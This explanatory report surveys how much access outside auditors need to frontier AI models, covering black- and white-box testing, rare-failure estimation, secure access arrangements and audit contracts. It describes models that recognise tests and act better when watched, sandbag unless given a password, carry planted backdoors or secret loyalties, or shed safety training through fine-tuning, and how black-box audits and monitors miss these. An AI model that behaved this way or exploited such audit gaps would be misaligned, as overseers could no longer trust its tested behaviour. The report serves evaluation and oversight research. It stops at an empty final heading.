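A model can pass an auditor's tests for several reasons. If an auditor sends a new model 500 requests for help with a cyberattack and gets 500 refusals, the model may lack the knowledge to help. It may also have the knowledge but have learned to refuse, in which case a cleverer prompt could succeed. A separate filter may have blocked the requests before they reached the model, or the model may have recognised the test and behaved better than usual. The outputs look the same in all four cases, so the auditor needs to see more than the outputs to tell them apart.

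### Black-box, white-box and outside-the-box access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sets out the terms that later work on audit access has used. Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs to a system and examine its outputs. White-box access lets an auditor examine the model's weights, its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) and its gradients (which show how a small change to the input or the weights would change the output), and also fine-tune the model. Outside-the-box access, a term the paper introduced, covers information around the model, such as training data, code and the results of internal tests.

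The main argument against relying on black-box audits is that a model has too many possible inputs to test more than a tiny share, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. Their tests can find failures but can't rule out others. They also can't show whether a behavior comes from the model or its filters. A developer that knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

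The evidence comes largely from research on attacks. With gradients, software can calculate which changes to a prompt bring a model closer to a harmful answer. Some of the most effective attacks on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 2 were prompts that researchers had first calculated on open models. Other researchers fine-tuned models on a few harmful examples and almost entirely undid their safety training. Researchers who could inspect widely used training datasets found child abuse material that others had overlooked.

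The paper shows convincingly that auditors with more access can use more techniques. It gives weaker evidence that they reach better conclusions, because it surveys methods and doesn't compare auditors with different access to the same model. The attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 could even support either side, since an auditor with only black-box access could have reused the same prompts.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue for black-box tests. If a system gives a harmful answer during a test, there is no doubt that the system produced it. Other evidence is less direct. For example, a dataset may contain instructions for an attack that the model never learned. Black-box tests are also cheap and reveal few trade secrets, and an auditor can run the same test on different companies' systems or repeat it after a model changes. Cen and Alur conclude that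 every auditor should have at least black-box access. They accept that it doesn't show what developers intended or whether they followed good practice, but think that full access to the training process is often unnecessary.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since both would keep black-box tests. How much more an auditor needs to see depends on the claim being checked. Auditors can largely settle from outputs whether a chatbot gives men and women the same career advice on average, but not whether any prompt could get it to help with a cyberattack, or whether the company investigated the last time one did.

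People use the term "grey-box access" in conflicting ways. For Casper and colleagues, it means a limited view of the model's internals, such as output probabilities. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, include some fine-tuning in the term. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to logs, prompts and records of an agent's actions, but not the model's weights. An audit report should therefore list the components the auditor saw.

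### The components one by one

| Component | Risk it helps detect | Method | What an auditor without it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | Harmful answers, bias, unsafe actions | Test questions, jailbreaks, simulated tasks | The developer's whole account of the model's behaviour |
| Visible reasoning | Deception, deliberate underperformance | Read what the model writes before it answers | That a poor result reflects a lack of ability |
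| Output probabilities | Rare harmful answers | Measure how likely each answer was | That answers missing from a small sample are also missing in use |
| Fine-tuning | Suppressed abilities | Train a copy briefly on relevant examples | That safety training removed an ability and didn't just hide it |
| Activations and weights | Hidden goals, unspoken recognition of tests | Look for internal signals, or alter them and watch the effect | That the model's words reflect its internal workings |
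| Versions without safeguards | The full extent of dangerous abilities | Repeat the tests on a model that doesn't refuse | That the model can't do what it refuses to do |
| Training data | Planted behaviour, dangerous knowledge | Search and screen the data | The developer's description of the data |
| Safeguard and monitoring systems | Weak filters, missed incidents | Attack each filter separately; feed the monitor known breaches | The developer's detection rates |
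| Logs of internal use | Control incidents, undisclosed agents | Search for breaches and compare them with the incident list | That the company found and disclosed its incidents |
| Internal test results | Selective reporting, weak tests | Compare full results with the published ones | That the published results are typical |
| Staff | Shortcuts, ignored warnings | Interview people who did the work | That practice matches the written procedures |

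**Reasoning and probabilities.** In the cyberattack test, the model might write in its reasoning that it knows the answer but shouldn't give it. That would rule out ignorance in a single query. Output probabilities are useful when the model seems to refuse every time. Before choosing each word, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next word. If it has a 0.1% chance of starting its answer with "Sure", an auditor with access to the probabilities can read that number directly, whereas someone who sees only the chosen words would need about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing "Sure" at least once.

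**Fine-tuning and versions without safeguards.** Some developers keep a "helpful-only" version of a model, which hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. If this version also fails the cyberattack tasks, the model probably lacks the knowledge. If it succeeds, the public version's safety depends entirely on its refusals and filters. Fine-tuning is another way to test for hidden knowledge. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared attacks that only change the prompt with attacks that alter the model, and found that brief fine-tuning could bring back suppressed knowledge that prompting missed. This test is also realistic for open-weight models, since users can fine-tune them too. But fine-tuning can teach a model something new as well as reveal what it already knew, so the auditor should run the same training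 on a model known to lack the ability.

**Activations and weights.** A probe is a simple classifier that looks for a pattern in a model's activations, such as one that tends to appear when the model is lying. Probes can sometimes provide evidence that a problem is absent, which outputs rarely do. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users' political views. If classifiers can't tell from the activations whether a user said they were conservative or liberal, the chatbot is unlikely to be tailoring its answers to that information, though the classifiers may have been too weak to detect it. An auditor can use probes without a copy of the weights if the developer runs the requested analysis on its own computers.

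Access to the **training data** lets an auditor check whether the model learned the answers to its tests in advance, and whether someone planted a harmful behaviour. A small sample may not be enough. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) cites research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a secret trigger. If those documents were among 10 million, an auditor who read 100 at random would have a 0.25% chance of seeing one. The auditor would need to run screening software over the whole collection.

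**Safeguards and monitors.** Black-box tests show how well the model and its filters work together, which is what matters to an ordinary user. But if the filter stops 99% of harmful requests and the model on its own refuses only 20%, staff who use the model without the filter have little protection, and so does the public if someone steals the weights. Only testing the model and filter separately would reveal this. An auditor can test a monitor by mixing records of known breaches into ordinary logs and counting how many it catches.

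**Logs of internal use.** An auditor who searched Anthropic's outgoing traffic in June 2026 might have found the visa applications that its model had sent to the State Department in May. Brundage and colleagues also list records of computing use among the things auditors may need. If the company's declared projects account for only 80% of its logged computing, the auditor can ask about the rest and may discover an undisclosed training run or group of agents. Internal logs don't show everything, so the auditor should also read complaints from users and outside researchers. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that both groups often see behaviour that doesn't emerge in controlled tests.

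**Internal test results.** Charnock and colleagues describe an evaluation in which OpenAI assured METR that the company's internal results did not contradict METR's findings. This assurance had some value, but METR couldn't check it. With the full results, an auditor can see whether the company tested the model only with its safeguards switched on, or ran a test several times and published the best run. The auditor can also avoid repeating work and concentrate on what the company missed.

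**Staff.** Staff can tell auditors which documents matter. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them none. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people. The engineer in the earlier example could tell an auditor about the shortened test in a minute. Staff can be mistaken or afraid to speak, so the auditor should check what they say against emails and logs. Chiodo also wants the audit team to include someone with the skills of each role on the developer's team, because an auditor who has never trained a model may not know what to ask the people who do.

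### Finding a one-in-a-million behaviour

Some harmful behaviours are too rare for ordinary tests to find. If a behaviour appears on a fraction $p$ of prompts, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent random queries is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a behaviour appears on one prompt in a million, an auditor who runs 10,000 queries has only about a 1% chance of finding it, and would need about 3 million queries for a 95% chance. A service that handled 100 million prompts a day would produce the behaviour about 100 times a day. Even if all 10,000 queries pass, the result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times the rate in this example.

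An auditor with a large budget could send 3 million queries, but false alarms could far outnumber the roughly three real cases, as with monitoring agents. The calculation also assumes that the auditor's prompts resemble those of real users.

Inside access can help auditors choose tests in which the behaviour is more common. If they could pick prompts on which it was 1,000 times more frequent, about 3,000 queries would give them a 95% chance of finding it. Researchers have tried three main ways to narrow the search or estimate the risk without waiting for a failure.

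**Extrapolating from near-failures.** In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used output probabilities to measure how likely each prompt was to produce a harmful answer, even if the model's actual answer was harmless. They took the ten riskiest prompts in a small test, fitted a line to their scores on a transformed scale, and extended it to predict how risky the worst prompt in a much larger set would be. When they used 900 prompts to forecast misuse risk for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is accurate enough to warn a developer of a problem, but not to certify that a model is safe.

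**Steering the model towards harm.** *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, then corrects for the alteration. The corrected estimate is

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}h_i\,\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}$$

where $h_i$ is 1 if answer $x_i$ is harmful and 0 if it isn't, $P$ is the probability of that answer under the original model, and $Q$ is its probability under the altered one. Suppose a tenth of the altered model's answers are harmful, and each of those is 100,000 times less likely under the original. The estimate is then 0.1 divided by 100,000, or one in a million, and the auditor may need only a few hundred answers to get it. This method finds rare answers to prompts the auditor has already chosen. It doesn't find rare prompts.

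**Searching the activations.** *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) introduced methods that use a model's internals to estimate how often random inputs would produce a particular output. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, split the search into stages. Their software generates many sets of activations, keeps those closest to producing the output, varies them and repeats. This can split a one-in-a-million event into six successive one-in-ten events, each easy to measure.

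All three can still miss the behaviour. If it depends on a secret password, test prompts without the password may show no sign of it, and extending the line from the ten riskiest would wrongly suggest the model was safe. Steering works only if the auditor knows which kind of harm to steer towards. Parulekar and Liu tested their method on models with one to four layers, far smaller than any commercial chatbot, and estimated the probability of a single word, not of a complicated behaviour such as deceiving a user. They also found that searches for rare inputs often find none and return an estimate of zero. An auditor should report such a zero as a failed search, because it doesn't show that the behaviour never happens.

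### Models that recognise tests

Even 3 million queries won't help if a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) that evaluators should now assume that test recognition always affects black-box results. It points out that recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all speculated in their reasoning that they were being tested.

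The best evidence that reasoning about being tested changes a model's behaviour comes from Apollo Research's work with OpenAI on the o3 model. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed this reasoning, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted it in a separate comparison. An auditor who can only read the reasoning couldn't run this experiment, because it involves editing the reasoning partway through.

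Auditors who read only a model's reasoning may also miss most cases in which it recognizes a test. Anthropic found that its Mythos Preview model mentioned being tested 0.8% of the time, while an analysis of its activations found signs of unspoken recognition 6.5% of the time. A different Anthropic technique, which translates activations into ordinary language, found such signs 16% of the time even though the model never mentioned a test.

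At a minimum, Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to be able to read a model's raw reasoning, fine-tune the model and test versions with fewer safeguards. They should also get access to its activations if they have reason to suspect that it recognises tests or hides its abilities. If a company uses an altered version of its model that is less likely to recognise tests, outside evaluators should be able to use it too. They should have the same access as the company's own evaluators unless the company can show that they don't need it.

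Apollo Research stands to benefit from more access, but this last request is hard to dispute. If the company thinks its own staff need a tool to trust the results, outsiders probably need it too. The figures are less certain. A signal in the activations may be a false positive, and changing a model's internals can produce misbehaviour that the model wouldn't otherwise show. Experiments with "honesty steering", described below, ran into this problem.

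Auditors can also learn about test recognition from outside the model. In August 2026 the non-profit Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but that models gave more cautious answers to people who seemed to work at AI companies. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer did. Chiodo suggests sampling a model's behaviour when it doesn't expect to be observed. Logs of ordinary use would allow this. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that reviewing random conversations doesn't let auditors anticipate new problems. Both are right, but an auditor could still use the logs to check whether the model behaves in real use as it did in the tests.

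### Experiments that compare levels of access

Researchers can measure the value of access by hiding a problem in a model and seeing whether auditors find it. The results so far are mixed.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which is when a model hides its abilities during a test. One team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models, two of which did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbagging models using transcripts, prompts and probes. It caught one, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. The probes detected one sandbagging model, but the distracting habits also set them off.

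The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They still classified only two of the five correctly, which is worse than guessing. But training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it was a poor way to identify which models were sandbagging. This hardly matters to an auditor who wants to know how dangerous a model could be, because the trained model shows its full ability either way. With one team of auditors and so few models, the scores are only rough evidence, and models trained to respond to a password may be easier to unlock than ones that learned to sandbag by themselves.

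A much larger experiment found that internal access often didn't help. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each hide one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, and could make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. With only ordinary chat, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools, all black-box, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. They used another AI to write many varied prompts, such as ones that supplied the start of the model's answer or had the model write the user's side of the conversation.

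Tools that used the models' internals helped mainly with models that were easier to audit, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the hardest models, they lowered it by 3.8 percentage points. Honesty steering, which alters activations to make a model more truthful, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. The altered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on false leads.

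This result seriously challenges the idea that more access always makes an audit better. However, the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model that often misread useful evidence or didn't use the tools it had. A skilled person or a stronger agent might do better. The successful black-box tools also depended on writing the start of the model's answer, which most public chatbots don't let users do. The experiment therefore supports giving auditors flexible black-box access, and time to build good tools, before assuming that access to activations will solve the problem.

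Training data made a clearer difference in Lamerton and Roger's experiment. They trained models to encourage users with extreme views to take harmful actions that would benefit one politician, while behaving normally with everyone else. Five black-box techniques never detected this unless the auditor knew which politician to ask about, and even then none succeeded more than 17% of the time. An AI monitor that read 100 random samples of training data did better. When one sample in eight was poisoned, five of the seven samples it rated most worrying were poisoned. When about one in 32 was poisoned, it gave its highest rating to three samples, one of which was poisoned.

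These numbers are very small, and a careful attacker could write poisoned data that looks harmless. The 71% (five out of seven) is the share of top-rated samples that were poisoned, not a detection rate. About a dozen of the 100 samples would have been poisoned, and the monitor's top rating caught only five. Still, a single suspicious sample would give the auditor the name of the politician to ask about, which the black-box tests lacked.

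On this evidence, auditors looking for dangerous abilities should first ask for fine-tuning access and a version of the model without safeguards, and those looking for planted behaviour should ask for the training data. Activations seem worth having when a model may recognise that it is being tested, but auditors shouldn't conclude that a model is deceptive from a probe alone.

Charnock and colleagues also suggest varying access with the stakes. Black-box access and basic information may be enough for a minor update, while white-box access and comprehensive information suit a model whose abilities have jumped or whose release depends on the results. Auditors also need time to use this access. The EU's code of practice considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. That is enough time to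 run tests they had already written, but leaves little chance to fine-tune the model, follow up a strange result and repeat a failed test.

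## How auditors can be given access without leaks

An auditor who holds a copy of a model's weights, a key to an unreleased model or a list of working jailbreaks becomes a target for thieves. Copies can also leak without a break-in. In 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers its LLaMA model with unrestricted access to the underlying files, and someone published the full weights on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*). Most audits require use of a model but not a copy of it, so developers can usually let auditors work with sensitive material without letting it leave the company.

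### Two attacks on METR

METR (2026) has described two security incidents of its own. In March 2026 one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, in an app that AI had largely written. A fault in the app silently switched off the login page, which left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server and asked an agent for the key it used to reach a developer's models. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of model access, which the developer had given METR for free.

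METR was slow to notice because its evaluations normally use a lot of compute and produce many strange errors. It also had no bill to check and no way to set a spending limit on the key.

In May someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to get access to frontier models. The hackers used AI agents to search for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into giving up passwords. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a way to query its unpublished test results. The database should have held only results from public models, but it also contained some output from sensitive ones. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR paid a bounty. The attackers had probed the same address in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug.

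As far as METR can tell, the attackers took only one key to public models, and got no output from unreleased models, no keys to those models and no company secrets. In March, the damage was limited because METR keeps sensitive material behind internal barriers and this researcher had no access to it. In May, sensitive data was in the wrong place, and METR was lucky that an honest person found the security hole first. METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public apps from its internal systems and added alerts for unusual spending.

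A model can also get out of an outside organisation's systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that three of the intrusions the company disclosed in the summer of 2026 began in a misconfigured third-party test environment, where its models were running without their cyber safeguards. So a security check on an auditor should cover what can get out of its systems as well as who can get in.

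### The RUSI taskforce's framework

Hurel and colleagues wrote their framework for a taskforce at RUSI, a British defence think tank, with support from Google. The taskforce held three online workshops in late 2025 and consulted 39 experts. It didn't test its proposals in a real audit, so the framework relies on expert opinion, published research and known incidents, mostly from outside auditing.

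The framework adopts Charnock and colleagues' three levels of access (black-box, grey-box and white-box) and lists seven security risks:

| Risk | What could happen | Suggested controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone copies the weights, or trains an imitation on the model's answers | Secure hardware, a ban on exports, logged sessions |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about the training to build a similar model | Access only to what the test requires |
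| Model manipulation | Someone plants a backdoor or removes safeguards | None listed separately |
| Jailbreak | Someone learns how to defeat the safeguards | Time limits, coordinated disclosure |
| Accidental exposure | Someone leaves secrets in an open folder | Training, software that blocks leaks |
| Credential compromise | Someone steals the auditor's password or key | Hardware security keys, a security check before access |
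| Access persistence | An account still works after the audit | Automatic expiry, a closing checklist |

The framework also rates each kind of access as high, medium or low for each risk. By these ratings, the ability to change a model's internals is the most dangerous. Oddly, the list of controls has no entry for model manipulation, although it does suggest isolating any fine-tuning. A developer could remove most of this risk by letting the auditor alter a separate copy of the model and then deleting that copy.

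The ratings are a useful checklist but a poor guide to how much risk an audit adds. Ordinary queries get a high rating for jailbreaks, for example, even though any customer of a public model can send them.

Hurel and colleagues also make the developer responsible for every technical control, but both attacks on METR exploited or probed systems on the evaluator's side. The security check the paper proposes for evaluators would help if it also covered researchers' personal servers.

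### Five ways to give access

Developers don't seem to have published prices for these arrangements, so the costs below are rough comparisons.

| Arrangement | What the company sees of the auditor's work | Main costs | Tests it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research interface | Every prompt and answer, unless it agrees not to keep them | Low: adding functions to an existing service | New kinds of analysis of activations; searches of training data or logs |
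| Locked-down remote environment | Potentially every command, file and result | Moderate: a separate system, and staff to check exports | Tests that need the auditor's own servers or a rival's model |
| Secure hardware | The agreed code and the final result | High: specialist engineering | Open-ended exploration; interviews |
| On-site work | Files opened, searches run, questions asked | Moderate to high: supervision and staff time | Long tests; tests the auditor wants to keep secret |
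| Embedded evaluators | Much the same, over months | Highest: vetting, support, long-term staff | Secret tests; direct comparisons with rivals' models |

With a research interface, the developer gives the auditor a key that expires when the audit ends. The key unlocks functions that ordinary customers lack, such as output probabilities or fine-tuning, and the auditor runs tests from its own computers. This is quick to set up, but the key works for anyone who steals it, and a key to a model without safeguards would be much more dangerous than the one METR lost. A developer that keeps the auditor's prompts could also train its next model to pass the same tests.

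In a locked-down remote environment, the auditor logs in to a computer on the developer's network, installs approved tools and examines the weights or logs there. The developer blocks downloads and checks each result before releasing it. An auditor could still photograph the screen, so the developer has to trust the people it lets in.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) includes such "clean rooms" among the options for handling sensitive information. It also suggests combining outside specialists with an internal audit chief who reports to the board, which makes it easier to vary who sees what. Internal staff could then examine the most sensitive items. This would reduce leaks, but outsiders would have to trust an insider about the items they most want to check.

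Secure hardware can let an auditor test a model without the developer or the auditor seeing the other's secrets. Some chips can encrypt the memory a program uses and issue a signed statement of which software is running. The developer encrypts its model and the auditor encrypts its tests. A key server checks the signed statement before releasing the keys, and the machine outputs only what both sides agreed to, such as a score. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a similar system for protecting weights and customers' data. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), FAR.AI's account of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, reports that the non-profit OpenMined is working on audits of this kind. Such audits would suit an auditor whose tests contain classified information.

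Limiting the output makes it very hard to steal a large model. If each test releases 1,000 numbers of four bytes each, copying two terabytes of weights would take about 500 million tests. The limit wouldn't protect a short secret, such as a password in the training data, so both sides need to inspect the code first. That inspection also slows down follow-up on strange results. According to the workshop account, users also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, the chips offer poor protection against sophisticated physical attacks, and current systems are typically impractical for running the largest models at scale.

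On-site auditors read records on the company's machines, interview staff and leave with notes that the company has checked. METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face break-in, without payment, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Auditors also need the network gateway's logs to check transcripts against, because 7% of the transcripts that METR examined were spoofed.

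Embedded evaluators can follow a model from training through internal use. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that testing the final version of a model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (Apollo Research, 2026) says developers should show that their models never tried to subvert them during internal use. An auditor who visits for a week can't verify this, because the claim covers the whole period of internal use.

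Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access in October 2026 and is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement gives them less than the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

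An embedded evaluator on a monitored company laptop may find it harder to steal weights than someone who fine-tunes a copy at home, so more access doesn't always mean a greater risk of theft. But an evaluator who spends months inside a company will learn about its training methods and plans, and no export check can remove that knowledge. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it needs barriers between teams to avoid carrying one company's secrets to the other. More than 100 people have signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for each developer to embed several organisations with different expertise. That would make it less likely that everyone overlooks the same problem, but every extra team means more accounts to protect.

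### Checking that the tested model is the one in use

An audit is of little use if the company then runs a different model. This can happen innocently, for example when a company updates a model or compresses it to save money. A dishonest company could also give auditors a safer model than its customers get.

The same AI service can behave differently for different users. According to Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed in the accompanying documentation that the model's performance would silently get worse if a classifier detected someone using it to develop frontier AI. An auditor measuring the model's research skills through the ordinary service might have underestimated them.

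Auditors can check for substitution by running the same prompt on a trusted copy of the model. This is normally difficult because models choose words partly at random, but *DiFR* (Karvonen et al., 2025) gets around the problem by using the same random seed for both runs. The outputs should then match almost exactly, apart from small numerical differences between machines. The method can detect a heavily compressed model (one that stores each weight in four bits) within 300 tokens, or a few paragraphs, at no extra cost to the provider. But someone has to keep the trusted copy secure, so the check would normally run inside the developer's network or on secure hardware.

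A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by showing mathematically that a particular model produced an answer, without revealing the weights. The main obstacle is the computing time required. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* cites 150 seconds per token on one processor core for Llama-3 8B, a small model. At that rate, proving a 500-token answer would take about 21 hours. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reduces proving time from minutes to milliseconds by relying on statistical properties of the computation instead of proving every step. Attestable, a start-up, announced in August that it had solved the problem of making zero-knowledge proofs practical.

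Anthropic has a working prototype that doesn't depend on a full mathematical proof. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reported in October 2026 that the prototype runs on the company's live service and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. Anthropic also now signs all its internal token traffic, which has revealed one rare, harmless fault. It renamed the project from "provable inference" to "inference verification" because it thinks something short of a formal proof can give enough assurance. It gives no figure for the cost. The project has so far aimed to protect the integrity of Anthropic's own systems, and a check that the company runs on itself wouldn't satisfy an auditor who distrusts the company.

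An auditor could record a digital fingerprint of the weights it tested, then check randomly chosen answers from real traffic against it. If the company used another model for 1% of requests, 300 checks would give a 95% chance of catching at least one. The fingerprint would also have to cover the model's standing instructions, filters and tools, since changing any of these can alter its behaviour even if the weights stay the same. Even if every answer matched, the model might behave worse in use than it did in a test it recognised, and the company might run a second model whose traffic the auditor never sees.

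### Time, money and staff

Even with good access, an audit can be out of date by the time it is published. METR assessed internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16, 2026, and published the results in May in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. By then, some of the companies had probably moved on to newer models.

Testing also uses a lot of computing power. METR normally uses so much that $600,000 of extra use over three weeks, from the theft in March, didn't immediately look unusual. Few auditors could pay such bills themselves, and free credits leave them dependent on the companies they are checking. METR is unusually well funded, with commitments of about $71 million raised in six months. Anthropic has promised to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments can support deeper access, including how evaluators are funded.

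Unreliable tools waste time and, as the theft at METR showed, can hide an attack. In a locked-down environment, auditors may also spend the first days getting their software approved and installed. Developers could avoid this delay by keeping an approved environment ready between audits.

Companies also have to spend staff time finding documents, explaining systems and checking exports. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions for one review of one of its risk reports, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. If ten evaluators each asked as many, staff would have to answer at least 240. A shared, secure document room would save some of that work. Small teams can still find a lot if the task is narrow. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

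AI can already do some of the testing much faster than people. Anthropic compared an automated system for attacking its biological safeguards with the human entries to its bounty programme, using eight questions and three generations of safeguards. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. It took one to two days, whereas the bounties ran for weeks or months. Outside auditors with a similar tool and enough computing power could run far more tests in a short time, though they would still need people to decide what to look for and to question the company's staff.

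## Independence, publication and redaction: the terms of an audit

An auditor with good access might find the engineer from the earlier example, who knows that managers cut a three-week test for biological risks to four days. The audit's contract determines whether anyone outside the company hears about the shortened test. Brundage and colleagues found that the public rarely sees the terms of these contracts, and that developers can strongly influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

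### What the contract decides

A company that can pick any auditor can avoid the one that criticised its last model. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement, disclosure of all financial relationships, and a waiting period before people can move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. They also want auditors to choose their own measures and adjust the scope as problems emerge. An auditor who may only check whether a four-day test followed its written procedure will probably find that it did, but can't assess whether the procedure was adequate.

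The engineer is much more likely to mention the cut in a private interview than with a manager in the room. If the company worries that staff will reveal secrets, it can check the draft report rather than the auditor's notes, which would show who said what.

The contract also determines how much of the finding the auditor can publish:

| What the contract allows | What the public would read about the shortened test |
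|---|---|
| The company can veto the report | Nothing |
| The company can redact, and the auditor can't mention it | A report that seems complete but leaves out the cut |
| The company can redact, and the auditor can say so | That the company removed information about its testing |
| The auditor can also say whether its conclusions depend on the missing information | That the testing was inadequate, for reasons the auditor can't give |
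| The company can remove only agreed kinds of secret | That managers cut the test from three weeks to four days, without the biological details |

Secretly redacting an audit report can be worse than blocking its publication, because the redacted report can mislead readers. Companies still need a chance to correct factual errors and protect real secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted version and giving the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.

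### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion from very different evidence, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how far an audit's conclusions depend on trusting the company. Three of the paper's authors work at METR, the evaluator whose audits are the main test of these ideas so far.

| Level | Access and duration | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
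|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some non-public information about a particular system, for a limited time | Whether that system has the properties the company claims, if the company's information is accurate | Whether the company as a whole manages its risks well |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, covering the company as well as its systems | Risks across the company, with less reliance on its statements | That the company hasn't hidden something important |
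| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems and processes, with few assumptions left unchecked | Most claims about the company's risks | That a determined company hasn't deceived the auditor |
| AAL-4 | Continuous verification, designed to withstand deception | That the company hasn't deceived the auditor about anything significant | That the models will never cause harm |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, so most companies would have to improve just to reach it. The two highest levels aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible. For example, an auditor trying to rule out a secret training run would need a reliable way to account for all the company's computing power.

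### METR's reviews before November

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models since October 2025, according to METR's *Updates*. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI automating AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff about using its models. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and lack of detailed questions.

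The October review covered misalignment, the risk that models pursue goals their developer didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

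Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made only small changes after hearing its comments. But METR saw examples that were missing from the public version of Anthropic's report, and they led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders can't check this judgment without those examples.

In mid-October, Anthropic gave a six-person METR team employee-like access, with company hardware, office space and almost the same internal tools as its own risk team, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). The report also says that Anthropic can't veto publication of the team's risk analysis. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does.

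### The November assessment

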